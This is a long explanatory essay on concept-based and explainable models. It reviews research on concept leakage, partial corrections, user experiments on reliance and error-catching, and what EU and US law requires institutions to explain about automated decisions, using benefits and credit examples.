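| Evidence | Changed jobs | Concept score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Yes | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Missing | No | 0.6 | 0.18 |
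| Complete | Yes | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Complete | No | 0.1 | below 0.01 |

The concept score is above 0.5 whenever evidence is missing and below 0.5 whenever it is complete, so it gets a perfect result on a test of accuracy. But its exact value also reveals whether the applicant changed jobs, and the final score depends on that. If an investigator opens a file of the second kind, confirms that a document is missing and sets the concept to 1, the final score jumps from 0.18 to 0.92, even though the concept score was already on the correct side of 0.5. The extra information could just as easily be something correlated with nationality, which the office might have left off the list on purpose.

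Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage of this kind for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the target, in bits. The true concept removes I(c; y) of that uncertainty, and the encoder's score removes I(ĉ; y). If the four kinds of file are equally common, H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether evidence is missing removes 0.31 bits, while the encoder's score removes all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

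Leakage can make two models that look identical in tests behave very differently when someone corrects their concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of simple shapes, giving the concepts less weight when training one of them. Both models identified the concepts and the final classes perfectly. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model's accuracy with that of a predictor trained on true concepts. One model did just as well, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower because its predictor relied on information that the true concepts don't contain.

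They also describe how this could harm patients. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for grade, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

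### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it to the predictor. The predictor can then use only the concepts on the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this restriction makes the model impractical, because real lists almost always omit something important.

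The main example is a standard collection of bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 labelled attributes such as wing colour. A model that used only 22 of the attributes, and was designed to let very little other information leak into them, identified 48 percent of the birds correctly. Another model, whose predictor could use the same 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled numbers, identified 73 percent.

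Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unlabelled part of the model contains the information about the target that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept stays in the part that changes when a user corrects that concept. He encourages benign leakage by adding a training penalty for wrong outputs when every concept has its true value. With this penalty, the model with 500 extra numbers responded well to corrections and used the named concepts in much the same way as the model with little leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted items, compared with 4.5 for two versions of the low-leakage model trained from different random starts.

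These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as evidence that people can understand the model. The extra 25 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 names don't convey, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But a model without leakage can still show completely how its concepts produced its output, even if those concepts describe birds poorly. A benefits office needs that kind of explanation to give Ms Meyer the reason it owes her.

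The claim about corrections has since weakened too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that his two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones can increase the average error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The corrected concept changes how the predictor uses the unlabelled numbers, which stay the same.

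Correcting only some concepts can also make a decision worse. In the three-concept model, suppose an applicant has an undeclared partner but has supplied all his documents. The encoder gives him 0.6 for "undeclared household", 0 for "friend's sofa" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "missing evidence". His final score is 0.63, so the office rightly checks him, but only because the second error offsets the low value for "undeclared household". If the investigator corrects only "missing evidence", the score drops to 0.48 and the model clears him. If she also sets "undeclared household" to 1, the score rises to 0.62 and he is checked again.

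This could happen occasionally in any concept model, with or without leakage. Verghese and colleagues focus on partial corrections that make the output worse on average, which they found more often when the list of concepts was less complete. Training for the case where a user corrects everything did not reliably prevent this. They therefore add to that training a penalty for each additional correction that increases the error, and report that the combination makes harmful corrections much rarer and less severe without losing accuracy.

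Institutions should care about partial corrections because staff will rarely check a whole list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines a correction's value by how much the model's accuracy improves when a user may change only a limited number of concepts in each case. The improvement depends on which concepts and cases people look at, so an office would have to decide which cases an investigator should check and which concepts to show her.

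### Short rules and sparse models

When the relevant facts are already in separate fields of the record, the office may not need an encoder. It could turn its logistic regression into a short scoring rule by dividing the weights by 0.25 and rounding them. A recent move then counts for 4 points, each missing document for 2 and each earlier application for 1, and the office checks anyone with 7 or more. Ms Meyer has 7. The investigator can work out in her head that Ms Meyer would have 5 if she supplied the missing document and 6 if she had not applied before.

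Rounding changes the decision for some people. An applicant who hasn't moved but has three missing documents scores 0.57 with the original formula, just enough for a check, but only 6 points with the rounded rule, which is too few. The office can at least find such cases by listing the possible combinations. The short rule for δ sepsis patients has the same appeal, but its many false alarms show that a short rule can lose a lot of accuracy.

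Like a scoring rule, a sparse concept model shows the user only a few items, but it selects them from a list that may contain thousands of concepts, and the selection can differ from case to case. Staff can learn a scoring rule once and know what it will do with the next file, whereas with a sparse model they have to read each new explanation and check that its concepts apply to the case. The sparse model's advantage is that it can work with images and text.

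Developers can also vary the formula that connects the concepts to the output. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses among several formulas, each using only named concepts. Users can restrict the formulas to operations they understand, such as addition and multiplication. More formulas allow greater accuracy but give people more to inspect.

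The number of formulas needed could quickly become unmanageable as concepts are added. If each formula is a weighted sum, the paper's upper limit on the largest error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of formulas and n is the number of concepts. Halving that limit takes 8 times as many formulas with 6 concepts, but 1,024 times as many with 20. Real tasks may need far fewer, particularly if the true relationship is close to a weighted sum. The explanation is also incomplete, because the part of the model that chooses the formula works from the original input. Ms Meyer could learn which formula the office applied to her and still not know why it used that one.

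### Two experiments with users

Most of this research tests corrections by inserting the right answers automatically, but real users have to notice that a concept is wrong and decide to change it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 705 participants in total, on whether users do this. Two earlier studies of concept-based explanations had only 13 and 15 people per group.

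In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts included "time pressure", "operational tone" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, and the model's concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with the six concepts, or the answer with concepts that the participant could switch on and off.

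Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right about eight of them. A participant who always followed the model would therefore have scored 80 percent.

| Correct answers, percent | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and changeable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

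With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. But concepts seemed to help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, 68 percent of those who saw fixed concepts got the right answer, compared with 55 percent of those who saw only the model's answer. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

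Among participants who could switch concepts on and off, 36 percent in the email experiment and 35 percent in the sparrow experiment never did so. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy in the sparrow experiment rose from 83 to 86 percent, which was only just significantly better than the 79 percent for people shown the answer alone. Leaving them out of the email analysis did not change the conclusions.

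Participants mostly used the switches as intended. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model got wrong and 5 percent of those it got right. They were correct on 88 percent of the photographs where they changed something and 79 percent of the rest. In the email experiment, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones, but were no more accurate on the emails where they changed something than on the rest.

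Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the switches may have been more motivated. They doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, because excluding inactive participants did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. To settle the question, researchers would have to get a randomly chosen group to use the switches.

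The researchers also excluded 38 percent of the people they recruited for the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and the failures were concentrated in the group without help. The results did not change when the researchers restricted the analysis to the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned completely at random.

### Why the email concepts helped less

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts need to be easy to identify. Two of the researchers independently labelled the items from both experiments and agreed on 90 percent of the sparrow labels but only 74 percent of the email labels. Someone who sees a bird with a striped chest can tell that the model has missed the stripes. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is a matter of opinion, so a user who disagrees with the model can't be sure which of them is wrong.

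The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the tasks differed in other ways. People are used to judging emails and may have felt less need for help. The email model was also poor at detecting some of its concepts. On 1,000 test emails, it found only 7 percent of those labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment and 24 percent of those labelled as asking for a reply. A language model produced these labels from experts' examples, so the labels may contain errors.

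The screen could also be misleading because it showed each concept as present or absent, while the predictor used graded scores. The instructions warned participants that the same combination of concepts could lead to different answers, but a user who saw this happen could not have worked out why.

Bogani and colleagues did not test the concepts that welfare or child-protection agencies use, so any conclusion about those concepts is an inference. "Neglect" and "ready to work" seem much closer to "operational tone" than to "striped chest". Two social workers can read the same file and disagree about whether it shows neglect. If one of them labelled the training files and the other corrects the model, the correction may only replace one person's judgement with another's.

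Professionals have advantages over the participants. Training and written definitions may help them agree. They can also visit a family or phone an applicant, so their corrections can add facts missing from the file. An agency could replace "neglect" with things that are easier to check, such as "missed two health appointments" or "no working heating at the last visit". People would probably agree more often about these, but the list would leave out much of what a social worker means by neglect. The agency would then have to accept either a less accurate model or one whose scores depend on more than the concepts on the screen.

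## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

The email and sparrow experiments compared people who had no help, people who saw only the model's answer and people who also saw its concepts. Researchers test heatmaps, attributions and written reasons in the same way. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the prediction, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of the explanation. Several recent experiments have no unaided group, so they can measure whether the explanation helped but not whether people would have done better without the model.

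### Following advice and catching errors

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers use cases with known answers and make sure that the model gets some of them wrong. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right, F is the share of its correct advice that people follow, and O is the share of its wrong advice that they override. An explanation that makes people trust all of the model's advice more raises F and lowers O. If the model is usually right, accuracy improves even though people are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

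This seems to have happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars whether the prices in German online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. One group saw only its overall verdict, and a second group also saw a written explanation. A third group saw explanations along with separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details.

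| Out of 100 decisions | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 51 | 54 | 58 |
| Overrode correct advice | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Followed wrong advice | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct decisions in total | 62 | 64 | 67 |

Between the first and last columns, correct decisions rise by 5 in 100, and people accept 2 more of the model's errors. The increase in accepted errors is too small to be statistically reliable, but nothing suggests that people got better at catching errors. Every group did worse than the model alone, which would have scored 75.

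The same change in behaviour could make decisions worse where the model is often wrong. People in the last group followed 77 percent of the correct advice, compared with 68 percent in the first group, but they overrode only 35 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 44 percent. By the formula above, if the model were right in only 40 percent of cases, accuracy would fall by about one point. A benefits model that is accurate on average could easily be this inaccurate for unusual applicants, such as people who have just lost their home in a fire.

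A fourth group saw the separate verdicts without explanations, so Mishra and colleagues could isolate the effect of the explanations. The explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 percent (odds ratio 1.16, 95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). The gain was small, and it was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm.

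The separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. People followed the advice more often when the verdict from the photographs agreed with the one from the technical details, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the two verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. Showing staff more of a model's working may therefore make them more likely to follow its advice without helping them judge whether it is right.

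### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The clearest evidence that explanations help comes from people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker marked 200 pictures of products as faultless or defective, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison. Everyone saw the model's quality score from 0 to 100. In one of the two conditions, workers also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the model located a possible defect.

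The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products correctly rejected and the share of faultless ones correctly approved. It was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with the heatmap, slightly above the model's own 95.6 percent. The median error rate fell to a fifth, but this slightly overstates the improvement, because the average error rate fell from 11.4 to 3.7 percent, or to about a third. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, 96.9 percent compared with 86.4 percent. They took no longer, at about five seconds a picture.

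In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each judged whether a lung lesion was visible in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but for a different reason than in the first experiment. Radiologists found 90.4 percent of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that they correctly cleared about 77 percent of the X-rays without lesions when they had heatmaps, and 68 percent when they did not.

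Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1 percent of the model's correct predictions, up from 72.4 percent without them, but overruled only 50.8 percent of its wrong ones, down from 57.7 percent. The explanation made the factory workers better at catching errors, while the radiologists mostly became more willing to agree with the model. The radiologists' decisions still improved on average, which a hospital could reasonably want, but it should not expect the heatmap to protect patients whose X-rays the model gets wrong.

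### Written explanations

Written explanations from language models have produced less consistent results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered each puzzle, then could change their answer after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the model's answer. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, when accuracy was 48.8 percent.

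A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten hard puzzles, of which the model got six right. One group had no help and solved 24.6 percent. The other four saw the model's prediction, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities for each possible answer. These groups solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and the experiment detected no difference between students who saw only the prediction and those who also saw one of the additions.

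When the model was wrong, students who read its explanation found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, while those who saw probabilities did so 37.5 percent of the time. With 20 students in each group, the differences in recovery from model errors fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also received predictions from different models, so one set of errors may have been easier to spot.

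The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The model was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Percent | Prediction only | With probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 63 | 55 | 68 | 89 |
| Recovered from wrong advice | 28 | 35 | 36 | 48 |
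| Correct answers | 49 | 47 | 56 | 73 |

In this study, the model's own explanation improved both kinds of reliance, and only the students who saw it scored above the model's 60 percent. Those who saw just the prediction would have scored higher by copying it every time. But students who read the explanations still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. Each group had 20 students, all with a background in science or engineering, so the study needs repeating with people who make such judgements at work.

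Marusich and colleagues tested people on tasks closer to those of a bank or a welfare office. Participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, supplied the predictions and wrote explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the model. No style detectably changed people's accuracy, perhaps because they also followed more of the model's wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

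Asking staff whether they like an explanation doesn't show an institution whether it works. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the American state pension. Everyone saw the best choice after each practice answer. One group also read explanations with useful advice, a second read explanations with no new information, and a third read no explanations. The first two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. In a later test without help, the group given useful advice earned higher bonuses than both other groups and made smaller errors than the group given no new information. Its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group given no explanations (p = 0.073), so the evidence that it learned more is mixed.

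### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools many experiments, which reduces the influence of any one task or small sample. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

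People working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or model, working alone (g = −0.23). Explaining the model's output did not significantly change either result. The researchers suggest that others in the field should focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and models.

The person's skill mattered much more. When people alone were better than the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks with the same screens and the same model accuracy.

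| Correct, percent | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, an office might gain more from training its investigators than from changing what appears on their screens.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

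That finding is weaker than the p-value makes it look. The analysis tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The analysis also measured the gain over people with no help, so it doesn't show that adding an explanation to a prediction improves decisions. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, including most of the risk scores that public agencies use.

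A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and others made a more direct comparison. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that people performed better with help from a model, but that adding explanations to the model's predictions had no additional effect. The pooled evidence therefore gives little reason to expect explanations to help in general. The Siemens and LSAT results are large enough to suggest that they sometimes do, and several researchers have tried to work out when.

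### Whether the advice is easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps when it lets someone check the advice with less effort than working out the answer themselves. In their example, a model predicts that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the model draws the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers quickly and spend time only on the bad ones. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

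Most explanations of risk scores, however, do not help people check the prediction. A list of the facts that raised a defendant's score shows how the model reached its prediction, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness to the model is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases. This goes too far, because an investigator who knows that a recent move was innocent needs to know whether it raised the score. But they are right that a faithful explanation does not show whether the prediction is correct. The investigator could learn from a perfectly faithful account of the office's formula why Ms Meyer scored 0.61, but not whether the office is about to overpay her.

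They support the argument with a table of 29 published results, which they sorted by whether the explanation let people check the model's answer. In all five cases where it did, people using the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The other 24 cases include tasks in lending, pretrial detention and sepsis treatment. In 21 of these, people using the model failed to outperform both. In the remaining three they succeeded, but they also did so when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence.

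The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results had been reported. Nobody had measured how long it took to check each answer and how long it took to work it out from scratch. Without those measurements, it is too easy to conclude that any explanation that failed to help must have been hard to check.

The Siemens result fits the account well. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and comparing that spot with the reference picture shows whether a part is missing. The radiologists' result fits less closely. The heatmap marks a shadow, but they still have to judge whether it is a lesion, and they did not get better at overruling the model. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues also could not use a paragraph of reasons to check a prediction about someone's income, and their accuracy did not improve.

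It is less clear whether the LSAT result fits the account. The argument is on the page, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against it, and the account therefore seems to predict the improvement. But Fok and Weld's table includes an earlier experiment on logical reasoning with written explanations, which they classed as not allowing checking. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier research. If the classification is right, the success of the model's explanations counts against the account. If it is wrong, the account has to explain why the experts' explanations helped so much less. Perhaps the model's were clearer or set out more steps, but the experiment did not test this.

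Explanations can also improve decisions without making the model's advice easier to check. The used-car buyers did slightly better because they followed good advice more often. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Fok and Weld count highlighted words in deceptive reviews among the explanations that people cannot check. Such gains are still consistent with their claim, which is about when a person using a model does better than either would alone. They expect explanations to help whenever they persuade people to follow a model that is better than they are. Being able to check the advice therefore still explains when people catch a model's errors, but it does not explain every improvement in accuracy.

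Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) more directly tested aids for checking answers. They gave 162 people answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that a language model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30 percent of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third read a language model's explanation of the answer.

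| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Answers accepted, percent | 72 | 65 | 87 |
| Correct judgements, percent | 86 | 83 | 81 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the group with explanations was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. Judging from the averages in the table, it caught about 40 percent of the planted errors, compared with about 74 percent for people with the article and about 81 percent for people with the passages. The explanation group also appears to have accepted nearly all the correct answers, which offset the missed errors in its overall accuracy.

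The setup put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. People who read the explanations also could not open the article. A more balanced explanation might have misled them less. Still, the result suggests an important limit on making checking easier. People could check the answer against evidence in the passages, whereas the explanation was only a second opinion to accept or reject. The explanation was quicker to read, but much of the time saved came from people not checking the answer.

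For a benefits office, then, the best explanation may be a pointer to the evidence. If the model flags Ms Meyer because a bank statement is missing, the screen can open her file at the gap, and the investigator can see within seconds whether the statement is there. Predictions about the future, such as whether a borrower will default or a child will come to harm, can't be checked this way because the outcome hasn't happened yet. "Undeclared household" falls in between, because the file can't settle it, but an investigator who sees that the address was the reason for the flag at least knows what to ask when she phones.

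## What does the law require an institution to explain?

A benefits office can choose what to show its investigators by testing what helps them, but the law also sets minimum requirements. Some rules require that staff can interpret a model's output, while others entitle the people affected to reasons, and the same explanation may not satisfy both. An investigator should know how often the model is wrong about people who have just moved, but that figure wouldn't tell Ms Meyer why the office picked her.

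### What staff must be able to interpret

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a model, from the deployer, the institution that uses it. The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A model for checking benefit applications would probably count as high-risk because it affects access to essential services.

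*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions have to cover accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

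The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article prescribes a type of explanation. To interpret Ms Meyer's 0.61 correctly, an investigator needs at least to know that it estimates the chance that a past investigator would have marked her file, not the chance that the office is about to overpay her. The number may be too high even as an estimate of that first chance if marked files were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applications, as they seem to have been in Amsterdam. A page of instructions could explain this without an attribution or a heatmap.

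The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explanation techniques for supplying the information that Article 13 requires. An attribution could help an investigator see which facts raised the score. But in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with explanations caught fewer errors than people who could check the source. A provider that adds explanations to satisfy Article 14 without testing whether they help staff find errors could therefore increase the bias that the article warns about.

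These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, which include many medical devices, Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

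### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives some people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

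Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had given CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it replied that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false, because the score indicated very good credit while the actual assessment had led to her refusal.

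The GDPR entitles someone in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. CK also has a right to give her view of the decision and contest it, which she can't do effectively unless she understands the reasons. The explanation therefore has to be concise and easy to understand, as well as faithful to what the firm did.

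An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula by itself or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The firm cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse either. It has to describe the procedure in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The firm must also explain any difference between the actual result and the one it sent her.

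Trade secrets can limit what CK sees, but the firm must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much to pass on. The same procedure applies to information about other people. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A judge could use the formula to check whether the firm's explanation is true, even if CK never sees it.

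### When a person makes the decision

The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions apply to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract.

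Ms Meyer would have a weaker claim because her score leads only to a check, after which an investigator decides. Her claim would be stronger if investigators routinely refused everyone the model flagged, although SCHUFA concerned contracts rather than benefits.

Proposed reforms had apparently not changed these rules as of this summer. The legislative package that originally included the AI Act amendments also proposes changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers separated out the AI amendments and passed them, while the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation.

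Article 86 of the AI Act could help more people in Ms Meyer's position, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a model's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. If the office refused Ms Meyer's application after a check, she could ask how the score had influenced the refusal. It is less certain that she could ask why the office had checked her, since a check may not have significant enough effects.

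The right covers only some Annex III systems, so a patient whose doctor used a model in a medical device would normally have to rely on other laws. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these restrictions may limit the right's practical effect.

It is also unclear whether the right applies yet. The amended Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on a literal reading people can already use it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, and an institution could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to explain. Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which gives the literal reading some support, but someone who asks for an explanation now can't count on getting one.

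### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives lenders a narrower but more detailed duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit either to state its reasons or to tell the applicant of the right to receive them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's examples of insufficient reasons, such as the lender's "internal standards" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

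*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why it counted. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

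Suppose an American lender refuses Mr Alvarez a car loan. Its model adds points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60. He has 52. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can compare his points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Points | Mr Alvarez | Just passed | All applicants | Below "just passed" | Below "all applicants" |
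|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 4 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Debt relative to income | 14 | 18 | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Recent credit applications | 12 | 11 | 18 | −1 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 18 | 19 | −4 | −3 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 68 | 9 | 16 |

These shortfalls equal his SHAP shares with the signs reversed, if the lender uses the same comparison group for both. If the lender states the two largest shortfalls, he learns either that his length of residence and debt counted against him or that his debt and recent credit applications did, depending on the comparison method. The commentary accepts both methods, so he could receive different reasons from the same model. He would not know which method the lender had used, and might reasonably try to fix the wrong thing.

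A model that doesn't simply add points causes a further problem. Suppose the lender switches to a neural network that gives Mr Alvarez 72 points but subtracts 20 because he has both moved in the past year and opened a credit account in the past six months. Using someone who has done neither as the baseline, SHAP assigns −10 to each fact. The lender then lists "length of residence" and "recently opened credit account" as its reasons, although neither fact alone would have lowered his score.

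Both factors affected the score, but Mr Alvarez will probably think that each is a problem by itself. Once he has lived at his address for a year, he will pass even with the new account. A counterfactual would show him this, but the notice doesn't have to include one. The commentary's two methods also assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of this network. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it is hard to say what that means without factor scores to compare.

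A lender can also give an inaccurate reason by choosing an unsuitable attribution method. Some versions of SHAP assign credit to variables that the model doesn't use. If the lender cited one of those variables in its letter, it would be giving as a reason a factor that the model never scored, which the commentary forbids.

### American guidance that no longer applies

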